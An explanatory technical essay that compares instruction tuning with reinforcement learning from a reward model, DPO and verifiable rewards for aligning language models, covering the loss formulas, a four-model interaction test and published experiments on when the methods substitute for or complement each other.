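# Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from a reward model: substitutes or complements in aligning language models?

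## The two training methods, and what it means to call them substitutes or complements

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from a reward model are the two main methods for turning a language model into an assistant that does what its users ask. Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from a reward model has the model write its own answers and trains it towards the ones that a separate trained model, the reward model, scores highly. OpenAI used both methods, one after the other, to make InstructGPT from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that recipe, which modern ones grew out of.

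Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from a reward model are both used to align language models, so a developer may wonder whether one could replace the other. Economists call two goods substitutes when having one lowers the value of the other, as with butter and margarine, and complements when having one raises it, as with cars and petrol. Applying these terms to training methods requires first an account of what each method does to a model, and then a definition that an experiment can test.

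### What a base model does with an instruction

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. In an example from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, a base model asked for the capital of France may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy. It does this because a list of questions is a plausible continuation of a question. After instruction tuning, a model replies that the capital is Paris.

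In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière (2023) describes three ways in which base models fall short. The first is the lack of helpfulness described above. When given a bare question, the original GPT-3 often repeated it or produced variations on it. Second, nothing built into base models favors truth, because training rewarded plausible text whether or not it was accurate. Third, base models have no tendency to refuse. Given the title of a manual for making anthrax, a base model is likely to produce a plausible manual, with correct instructions if the training text contained them.

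A base model may still have the ability to answer. If the prompt includes several worked examples of a task, such as English sentences with their French translations, a large base model will often handle the next one well. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

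A base model may also fail to stop generating text. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) tested the base model Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to everyday instructions. Its outputs averaged 26,514 on the benchmark's length count, and the average fell to 2,205 after instruction tuning.

### Instruction tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a model to raise the probability it gives to target answers chosen in advance. Instruction tuning is SFT on pairs of an instruction and a good response to it. This response is called a demonstration, and a person or another model may have written it.

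The developer first collects pairs of prompts and responses. InstructGPT's training set had about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations by hired labelers. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million examples, most of them machine-written. The developer then puts each pair into a chat template, a fixed format with markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. During training the model processes the whole text, but prompt masking ensures that only the response tokens count towards the loss. This keeps the model from learning to write users' questions.

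For an instruction *x* and a response *y* of *N* tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here π_θ is the policy, the language model viewed as a rule for choosing the next token, and θ is its parameters. Each term measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct next token, given the instruction and the correct tokens before it. If that probability is 0.9, the token adds about 0.1 to the loss, and if it is 0.01, the token adds about 4.6. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss.

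SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but differs in the data, the masking and the size of the steps. For OLMo 2, another open model, the peak learning rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. SFT can change a model's behaviour quickly. In an exercise that accompanies the RLHF Book, a base model with about a billion parameters rambles and repeats its prompts at first, but after a few hundred training steps it gives short answers and stops.

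The instruction-tuning formula gives no credit for a good answer worded differently from the demonstration, and it doesn't distinguish bad answers from worse ones. Instruction tuning also trains the model only on prefixes that the demonstrator wrote. In use, the model continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead to situations that training never covered, where further mistakes are more likely. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists these compounding errors, along with a heavy dependence on the quality of the demonstrations, as weaknesses that SFT shares with older forms of imitation learning.

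### Reinforcement learning from a reward model

This method starts with the developer sampling two or more responses to the same prompt and a judge marking which is better. Such preference data is often easier to get than demonstrations (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*), because a labeler who could not write an excellent answer may still recognize one. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

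The next step is to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the output layer. To connect numbers to comparisons they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, under which the probability that a judge prefers response *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

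where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two gives 88. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the textbook's full title), derives the training loss from this by maximum likelihood. For a preferred response *y*_w and a rejected one *y*_l it is

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

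Adding the same constant to all of a reward model's scores changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero and only the differences between them are meaningful.

Then comes the reinforcement learning itself. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes responses that scored better than expected more probable. The objective is

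$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The subtracted term is the KL penalty. It grows as the policy's responses become less probable under a fixed reference model, and β sets its strength. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, so without the penalty the policy would find odd text that the reward model scores too highly. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

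One can write down the policy that maximizes this objective exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If one response earns one point more reward than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e^(1/β) times what it was under the reference model. That factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

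In the standard pipeline the reference is the SFT model, and SFT enters in three other places besides. The SFT model writes the responses that people compare, the reward model usually starts as a copy of it, and so does the policy. When a paper sets "SFT" against "RLHF", it is therefore nearly always comparing SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name when people supply the preferences. When an AI supplies them the name is RLAIF.)

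### DPO and verifiable rewards

Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter way to use preference data, direct preference optimization (DPO). They solved the equation for the best policy backwards, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward quantity here is Z(x), a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the change in a response's log-probability from the reference model to the policy:

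$$m_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Putting β times this quantity in place of the reward in the reward-model loss gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_\theta(y_w) - m_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)$$

DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, but it does need a reference model. This is again the SFT model if there is one. If there isn't, Rafailov and colleagues first train the base model to imitate the preferred responses, which is SFT on a different dataset. Preference fine-tuning is the common name for reinforcement learning from a reward model, DPO, and methods related to DPO.

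Training with a verifiable reward keeps reinforcement learning but replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks, for instance, whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests. Much of the training of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, used rewards of this kind.

| Method | What the developer supplies | Whose responses the model trains on | Training signal |
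|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Instructions with demonstrations | A person's or another model's | Probability of the demonstration |
| Reward-model reinforcement learning | Prompts, and preference data for the reward model | Its own | Reward model's score, less the KL penalty |
| DPO | Preference data | Those in the preference data | Which response of a pair the judge preferred |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward | Prompts with a checkable result | Its own | Outcome of the check |

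Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how SFT and reinforcement learning interact comes from verifiable rewards, and it does not automatically apply to learned ones. A rule that gives zero to every wrong answer gives no training signal to a model that never answers correctly. A reward model also ranks bad responses against each other, so a weak policy can still learn from it. However, a reward model fitted to an SFT model's orderly answers may score a base model's less coherent ones unreliably, whereas a check on the final answer works the same for both. Prior SFT could therefore help with verifiable rewards by getting the model to produce some correct answers, and with a reward model by making the responses more like those it was fitted to.

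### A test with four models

A full test of how two methods relate takes four models that start from the same base: the base model itself, one with SFT only, one with reinforcement learning (RL) only, and one with both. Write S for a model's score on some benchmark. The interaction is the gain from both methods together, minus the sum of the gains from each alone:

$$I = (S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{base}}) - \big[(S_{\text{SFT}} - S_{\text{base}}) + (S_{\text{RL}} - S_{\text{base}})\big] = S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{SFT}} - S_{\text{RL}} + S_{\text{base}}$$

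The methods are complements when I is positive and substitutes when it is negative. I equals the gain from adding RL to the SFT model minus the gain from adding RL to the base model. It also equals the gain from adding SFT to the RL model minus the gain from adding SFT to the base model. So if SFT raises the gain from RL by ten points, RL raises the gain from SFT by the same amount.

| Invented case | Base | SFT only | RL only | Both | Interaction |
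|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 20 | 50 | 25 | 70 | +15 |
| Substitutes | 20 | 50 | 50 | 55 | −25 |

In the upper row, SFT alone adds 30 points to the base model's score and RL alone adds 5. Together they add 50, which is 15 more than the sum. RL adds 20 points when it is applied to the SFT model. In the lower row, each method alone adds 30 points, but together they add only 35. Once a developer has used either method, the other adds only 5.

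The model trained with both methods scores highest in both rows, so a top score for the combination shows only that adding the second method helps, not that the methods are complements. A developer with enough money would use both methods in either case. A developer with a tight budget could drop one method in the substitutes case and lose 5 points. In the complements case, the model would lose 20 points without RL and 45 without SFT.

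Researchers often use "complementary" more loosely, to mean that two methods have different strengths or that combining them gives the best result. Wang and colleagues, whose study includes all four models, use the word this way. They trained three base models on two instruction datasets. Their RL reward measures how close a response is in meaning to the dataset's reference answer. They compute it with an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, rather than with a learned reward model or a verifiable rule. With the Qwen2.5 7B base model, the INFINITY dataset and the smaller of their two embedding models, the win rates on AlpacaEval were 8.98 percent for the base, 21.01 for SFT, 26.34 for RL and 30.73 for both. Wang and colleagues present such results as confirming complementarity, but the interaction is −7.64 points, meaning that using both methods raised the win rate by 7.64 points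 less than the sum of their separate gains.

The pattern holds in most of the study's twelve combinations of three base models, two datasets and two embedding models. The model trained with both methods had the highest length-corrected win rate in eleven of them, and the interaction was negative in ten, ranging from almost zero to −26.81. The setup makes overlap likely, because SFT and the reward draw on the same reference answers. A reward model trained on preference data would bring in information that the demonstrations lack, so these numbers are weak evidence of how large the overlap is in ordinary RLHF.

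### The verdict depends on the scale

Suppose a judge compares each of four models with a fixed opponent exactly as good as the base model. The base model wins 50 percent of the time, the SFT-only and RL-only models each win 80 percent, and the model with both wins 94 percent. In percentage points, the interaction is 94 − 80 − 80 + 50 = −16, so the methods look like substitutes.

Expressed as odds, the same results are one win per loss for the base model, four for each single-method model, and about 15.7 for the model with both. Each method alone multiplies the odds by four, so if the two worked independently, together they would multiply the odds by 16, which is almost exactly the observed result. In log-odds, the logarithm of wins over losses, the interaction is −0.02, so on this scale the methods look additive, neither substitutes nor complements.

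Gains in percentage points shrink as the win rate nears 100 percent, because a model that already wins 80 percent of the time has only 20 points left to gain. Log-odds have no such ceiling, and they are the natural scale for pairwise comparisons because a difference in Bradley–Terry scores is the log-odds of one answer beating the other. Percentage points measure how many more users got the better answer, which may be what a developer cares about, so a careful study would report both.

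Even in real results, the interaction can change sign depending on the scale. With Llama 3.1 8B, INFINITY and the larger embedding model, Wang and colleagues measured win rates of 0.16, 14.92, 10.83 and 30.51 percent for base, SFT, RL and both. The interaction is +4.92 in percentage points but −3.41 in log-odds, because the base model's win rate is so close to zero that either method alone produces a very large gain in log-odds. A score that low is also unreliable, but the base model's true win rate would have to be about 4.6 percent for the log-odds interaction to reach zero.

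The interaction combines four scores, so it is noisier than an ordinary comparison of two. If the scores have independent errors of the same size, the error of the interaction is twice that size. Small interactions from single training runs are therefore best treated as zero.

### Preconditions and interference

People often use the word "complementary" for two other relations as well. One method may be a precondition of the other, so that the second does nothing without the first. Or one method may undo what the other has achieved.

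The argument for SFT as a precondition is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses the model itself produces. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all the responses are equally useless, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This is called the cold start problem. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between making a behaviour reachable and reshaping behaviour that is already within reach. Answers from outside the model can do the first because they show it things it would not yet write on its own, while training on the model's own responses mostly does the second. The RLHF Book also calls instruction tuning a prerequisite to RLHF.

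If SFT is a precondition for RL, the two interact positively, because RL improves the model only after SFT. But unlike complementarity, this dependence runs in one direction, since SFT works well without RL. RL might also need only a small amount of SFT, and further SFT might then produce gains that RL would otherwise have made. In that case, the two methods would be complements at first and substitutes later.

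The two methods interfere when a model trained with both does worse than a model trained with one. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), running SFT and RL as separate steps lets the bias from SFT grow too large and harms the final model. That survey covers reasoning models, which are usually trained with verifiable rewards, so it is weaker evidence about learned reward models.

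Wang and colleagues' results include several of these relations. The table covers Llama 3.1 8B with the TULU dataset and the larger embedding model, and compares the same four models on AlpacaEval, IFEval (which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, such as those on length or format) and MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning).

| Benchmark | Base | SFT only | RL only | Both | Interaction |
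|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.16 | 4.08 | 7.22 | 10.56 | −0.58 |
| IFEval | 17.99 | 58.39 | 13.67 | 65.83 | +11.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.95 | 23.11 | 34.15 | 24.79 | +0.48 |

On AlpacaEval the gains roughly add up in percentage points. On IFEval, RL lowered the base model's score by about 4 points but raised the SFT model's by about 7. The methods are complements there on any scale that keeps the scores in order, since one change would still be a loss and the other a gain. RL towards similar meaning apparently doesn't teach a base model to obey formatting rules, but it helps a model that has already learned to do so through SFT. On MMLU-Pro, SFT lowered the score by almost 10 points and RL afterwards recovered fewer than 2, so a developer who cared only about that test should have skipped SFT. The interaction is still close to zero, because it measures only whether the two effects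 add up, and harmful effects can add up too. Finding interference therefore requires looking at the four scores themselves.

### The missing model

Many studies don't test a model trained with RL alone. Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, an SFT model, and models trained with SFT and then RL. Such a comparison can show that RL improves an SFT model, but not whether SFT made RL more or less valuable. Suppose the base model scores 20, the SFT model 50, and the model with both 70. RL adds 20 points after SFT, so the methods are complements if RL alone would have scored below 40, and substitutes if it would have scored above 40.

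The omission is understandable because many parts of the standard pipeline depend on the SFT model. To train a model with RL only, a researcher must choose another starting point and another reference, usually the base model for both. The reward model is harder to separate from SFT. If it began as a copy of an SFT model and learned from comparisons of that model's responses, the "RL only" policy has benefited indirectly from SFT.

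The SFT-only model can have the reverse problem, because its score can include part of what RL achieved on another model. Millière notes that instruction tuning can replace RLHF when the demonstrations come from a model that has itself been through RLHF, and cites work that used GPT-4 to train a student nearly as well aligned as its teacher, according to human evaluations. Tülu 3's demonstrations likewise come partly from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Developers who train on such answers can skip RL themselves, but they still depend on the RL used to train the model that wrote them.

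## Theory: when the two methods should reach the same model

A developer with preference data can train the policy on it directly, as DPO does, or first train a separate reward model and then use reinforcement learning on new responses from the policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why the second method should work any better. The reward model learns about people's judgments only from the preference data, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, its scores cannot contain more information about those judgments than the data does. The policy's new responses add no such information either, because only the reward model labels them. Yet the second method usually performs better in comparisons by academic, industrial and open-source groups.

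The puzzle concerns two ways of using preference data. Offline methods such as standard DPO train on a fixed set of responses, while online methods train on new responses generated by the policy. Swamy and colleagues note that analogous arguments apply to SFT, but the information argument works only if instruction tuning and reward-model RL use the same data. In the InstructGPT recipe they don't, so RL can improve on instruction tuning just by adding new data. The theory helps establish how much of the difference between them would remain if the data were the same.

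### When the longer route changes nothing

Any policy can double as a reward model if one scores each response by its log-probability under that policy:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Swamy and colleagues call this a local reward model, because the score is a sum over tokens. They call the usual kind, which processes the whole response and outputs one number, a global reward model. Let Π be the set of policies that a given network can represent, R the set of available global reward functions, and R(Π) the set of local ones.

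Their first theorem assumes that the two sets of reward functions are the same, R = R(Π), and that training finds the exact optimum at every step. It also leaves out the reference model. In place of the KL penalty, the RL objective has a bonus for entropy, H(π), which is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its probability. Let r̂ be the reward model that fits the preference data best, and π̂ the policy that fits the data best when it serves as its own reward model. Then

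$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + H(\pi)$$

In words, RL on the best reward model ends at the policy that direct training would have found.

Both fits minimize the same Bradley–Terry loss over the same set of functions, so r̂ equals log π̂. The policy that maximizes reward plus entropy gives each response a probability proportional to e raised to its reward. Since the reward is log π̂, that policy is π̂.

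Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and judges preferred A in three comparisons out of four. Direct training gives A a probability of 75 percent. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons scores A 1.10 points above B, the lead that corresponds to a 75 percent preference. RL with the entropy bonus then turns that lead back into a probability of 75 percent for A.

A second theorem includes the reference model again. If the network can represent the exact optimum, reward-model RL with a KL penalty reaches the same policy as DPO. With the same data and the same reference model, the two methods would then be perfect substitutes. The assumption that R = R(Π) is plausible, since developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network.

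Swamy and colleagues also prove a result about SFT itself. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) is a method that uses demonstrations as if they were preference data. It treats the demonstration as the preferred response and a response sampled from the model as the rejected one. This looks like more information than SFT has, since the model now also trains on its own poorer answers. For a version of SPIN with a linear loss, the gradient is the SFT gradient plus a term that depends on the model's own samples. On average that term is zero:

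$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all responses add up to one, so pushing all of the model's samples down equally has no effect on average. The policy updates of linear SPIN and SFT are therefore the same in expectation, and sampling adds only noise. This theorem does not assume that the sets of policies and reward models match, but it covers only the linear loss. With a curved loss like DPO's, each pair's weight depends on how well the model already separates the two responses, so pushing the samples down no longer averages out to zero. The result still shows that, to differ from imitation, RL needs a signal that distinguishes the model's better samples from its worse ones.

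### What happened in practice

To see where the theorems fail, Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained each model with SFT on about 117,000 examples. The policies and reward models both started from the resulting SFT model and learned from the same roughly 93,000 human comparisons.

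Comparisons of DPO with PPO change both the algorithm and the data. To avoid this, Swamy and colleagues used DPO with the same hyperparameters in both arms. In the online arm, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a learned reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts.

Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO, contrary to the theorems. Its win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly the same with smaller and smaller fractions of the preference data. Online DPO also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, with no new human data, whereas a second pass of offline DPO did not produce the same gain. The reward model had evidently learned something from the comparisons that direct training had missed.

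Swamy and colleagues then examined five explanations, some from earlier work, and found none of them sufficient.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Responses from the policy itself are more informative | Their labels come from a reward model that learned from the old data |
| DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model | Adding a KL penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap, and both arms here used the same regularizer |
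| Extra samples make the optimization easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely changed its win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy when every training pair came from the SFT model |
| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses | They do, but they are already more accurate on familiar ones, and this needs explaining too |

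The evidence against the first explanation is the weakest. Samples that carry no new information can still help a learner with limited computing time, just as a worked example can help someone who already knows all the axioms. The test with extra prompts only partly addresses this, because it varied the number of prompts but not the sampling method. Swamy and colleagues say that these factors may contribute but are unlikely to be the full explanation.

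### Judging can be easier than generating

The explanation they keep relies on the generation-verification gap, which means that for many problems it is easier to check an answer than to produce one. For example, a rule for judging summaries might be fairly simple, but a policy that writes good summaries is more complicated because at every point in every possible text it must favour the words that will lead to a good summary.

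Neural networks can often learn a simple function from fewer examples than a complicated one, even when they are large enough to represent both. Fitting a reward model to preference data should therefore tend to produce a simple rule. RL then looks for the best policy under that rule, so the two steps search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while direct training searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the relevant optima lie within the sets considered, the two-step procedure gives the same result as direct training restricted to this smaller set. They know of no convenient way to impose the restriction except to fit a reward model and run RL.

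This is consistent with the first theorem, in which policies and reward functions correspond one to one, because the correspondence is much harder to compute in one direction. Finding the best policy for a reward means solving an RL problem, since the right next token depends on everything that could follow it. DPO writes the reward in terms of token probabilities, so it has to learn the solution to that problem from the preference data. An ordinary reward model learns only to score the finished text. RL then solves the problem, which takes computing time but no more human labels.

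Swamy and colleagues tested whether judging summaries is easier than writing them by varying the size of the reward model. The policy wrote several summaries and the reward model picked one, a procedure known as best-of-N sampling. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one picked no better. This would be expected if a small network is enough to judge summaries, but also if the limit were noise in the human comparisons, which a larger reward model cannot remove. The sizes differed by a factor of at most five, and picking among a few samples demands less of a reward model than RL does.

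They also built two tasks in which judging should be no easier than generating. In one, the summaries had at most two words, so they required almost no planning. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at best. In the other, the quality measure was ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference summary. A judge who knew the reference well enough to apply this measure could write it out. Online DPO brought no improvement here. A second pass of offline DPO brought a slight one, so there was still room to improve.

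Both results fit the explanation, and few other explanations predict them, but both have drawbacks as tests. A two-word summary gives a judge little to compare. On the ROUGE-L task, the learned reward model could not see the reference summary of a new post, so its scores may have been inaccurate. A cleaner test would vary the difficulty of generation while holding the reward model's accuracy fixed.

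These experiments are relevant here because they all used a learned reward model, but every policy went through SFT first, so they cannot show whether SFT raises or lowers the gain from RL. The explanation suggests that RL should add most to instruction tuning when people can recognize a good answer much more easily than a model can learn to write one, as with a long summary or a plan. In those cases, comparisons should teach a reward model things that the same effort spent on demonstrations would not teach the policy. The advantage should be small when the answer is only a word or two.

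### A model that can judge but cannot generate

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this account. They compare explicit reward models, which have a separate output for the score, with implicit ones, which take the score from the policy's own log-probabilities as DPO does. Implicit reward models usually rank responses less accurately. Razin and colleagues prove that these models don't have to learn to generate good answers in order to recognize them, which rules out one natural explanation for their lower accuracy.

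An implicit reward is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference model does. To score every correct response at least δ points above every incorrect one, the policy needs to make correct responses more probable by a factor of at most

$$e^{\delta/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1 and a margin of half a point, the factor is about 148. If the reference model gave a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy could separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be correct only about 148 times in a billion.

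Their experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, closed tours of a network that visit every point exactly once. Such tours are easy to check but hard to find. They trained a Pythia model with a billion parameters to prefer valid tours to invalid ones. On new examples, the implicit reward model ranked 99.3 percent of pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0 percent. Yet the policy behind the implicit reward model generated no valid tours, even for networks it had trained on.

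Razin and colleagues propose a different cause for the usual gap in accuracy: implicit reward models depend more on a response's exact wording. They trained implicit and explicit reward models to prefer responses that agree with a statement, then paraphrased the responses. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked only about 2 percent correctly. With ordinary chat data, implicit models were also less accurate than explicit ones on paraphrases and translations, but they did as well or better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code.

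This undermines one of Swamy and colleagues' arguments, which attributed the lower accuracy of local reward models to the difficulty of learning a generator. It weakens their claim about policies much less. A developer running DPO wants a model that writes good answers, and the Hamiltonian model shows that ranking pairs correctly does not guarantee this. Sensitivity to wording could itself explain why online training works better, because an explicit reward model can recognize a good answer in words that the preference data never contained. Under either explanation, a separate reward model is worth having even though it adds no information.

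The Hamiltonian model would also be a poor starting point for RL because of the cold start problem. The mathematics of SFT shows how demonstrations avoid this problem.

### Instruction tuning as reinforcement learning

The gradient that RL follows is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the reward times the gradient of the log-probability:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

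SFT uses no samples from the policy. For a demonstration *y*\*, it follows the gradient of log π(*y*\* | x). Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite this as an average over the policy's own responses. They let a reward of 1 pick out the demonstration, give every other response 0, and divide by the response's probability to cancel the effect of sampling:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

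The equation can be checked by writing the average as a sum over all responses, each weighted by its probability. The probability cancels the denominator, and every term except the one for *y*\* is zero. SFT is therefore RL with an exact-match reward and an extra weight of one over the probability of the demonstration.

The extra weight lets SFT teach a model a response it would practically never write. If a demonstration has 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half under the model, the probability of the whole response is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. A policy learning by exact-match RL would never sample that response and so would never get a reward. In SFT, the weight exactly offsets the rarity, which is why SFT can get a model past a cold start.

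The gradients of SFT and exact-match RL differ only in the weight, but the weight also changes what the training aims at. Suppose 60 percent of the demonstrations for a prompt give answer A and 40 percent give answer B. Exact-match RL earns the most reward by always answering A, while SFT does best by reproducing the demonstrator's mix of 60 percent A and 40 percent B.

The same contrast arises with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer earns 1 and not just the demonstrated one. Let *q* be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. Standard RL maximizes *q*, and maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, would maximize log *q*. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that standard RL optimizes only a first-order approximation of the likelihood. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the relation in full:

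$$\nabla_\theta \log q = \frac{1}{q}\nabla_\theta\, q = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{Pass@}k$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Standard RL keeps only the first term, the success rate on a single attempt. The later terms matter most for prompts that the model rarely gets right, where the factor 1/*q* is large. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) reports that Davis and Recht found that several popular RL algorithms for reasoning do gradient ascent on an increasing function of *q*. So with right-or-wrong rewards, much of the difference between RL algorithms and likelihood training is in how much weight they give to hard prompts. A learned reward model gives graded scores and has no such *q*, so this relation does not apply to it.

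Wu and colleagues regard the extra weight SFT gives to improbable demonstrations as a flaw, because it produces very large updates and the model may memorize those demonstrations. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning, removes this weight by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's probability. They trained five models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 15.9 percent before training, 18.0 after ordinary SFT and 31.6 after dynamic fine-tuning. Some of the gap between SFT and RL may therefore come from the form of the SFT loss rather than a lack of rewards.

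Dynamic fine-tuning can do worse than SFT on some tasks. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 medical questions. Average accuracy on three medical tests rose from 31.4 to 33.4 percent with SFT but fell to 29.2 percent with dynamic fine-tuning. They attribute the fall to drift, which they explain by the method's increasing concentration on demonstrations to which the model already assigns high probability. Adding a KL penalty to dynamic fine-tuning raised average accuracy to 42.0 percent.

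Zhu and colleagues also use a lower bound to relate the two objectives. Let *u* be the probability of a response under the policy divided by its probability under the source of the demonstrations. Since *u* is never less than 1 + log *u*, the expected exact-match reward is never less than the SFT objective times a positive constant, plus another constant. SFT therefore raises a lower bound on the RL objective. The bound is exact only where *u* is 1. When *u* is 2, 1 + log *u* is 1.69, and when *u* is 10, it is only 3.3. A better SFT score therefore becomes a weaker guide to the reward as the policy moves away from the source.

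Jiang and colleagues conclude from the identity that training with both objectives "ultimately collapses to the RL objective" and that the two stages reinforce each other. The identity doesn't establish the second conclusion. Two methods that follow the same formula with different rewards may complement, duplicate or counteract each other, depending on how the reward model scores the demonstrations relative to the alternatives.

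### One space of implicit rewards

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives an exact condition for instruction tuning and reward-model RL to reach the same model. Suppose SFT fits the demonstrations perfectly, so that the policy becomes the demonstrator's own distribution of responses, *p*_D. RL from the base model, with the base model π_ref as its reference, reaches the same policy if the reward is

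$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_D(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where c(x) can be any quantity that depends only on the prompt. A reward model would have to value each response by how much more often the demonstrator gives it than the base model does. Human comparisons have no particular reason to produce such a reward. Labelers may prefer answers that no demonstrator wrote, and they may dislike some that demonstrators wrote often.

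Even with this reward, running RL after SFT would still change the model. The reference is now the SFT model, so the same evidence counts twice. If the base model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the demonstrator favours one by 80 to 20, SFT raises the probability of the favoured answer to 80 percent, and RL then raises it to about 94 percent.

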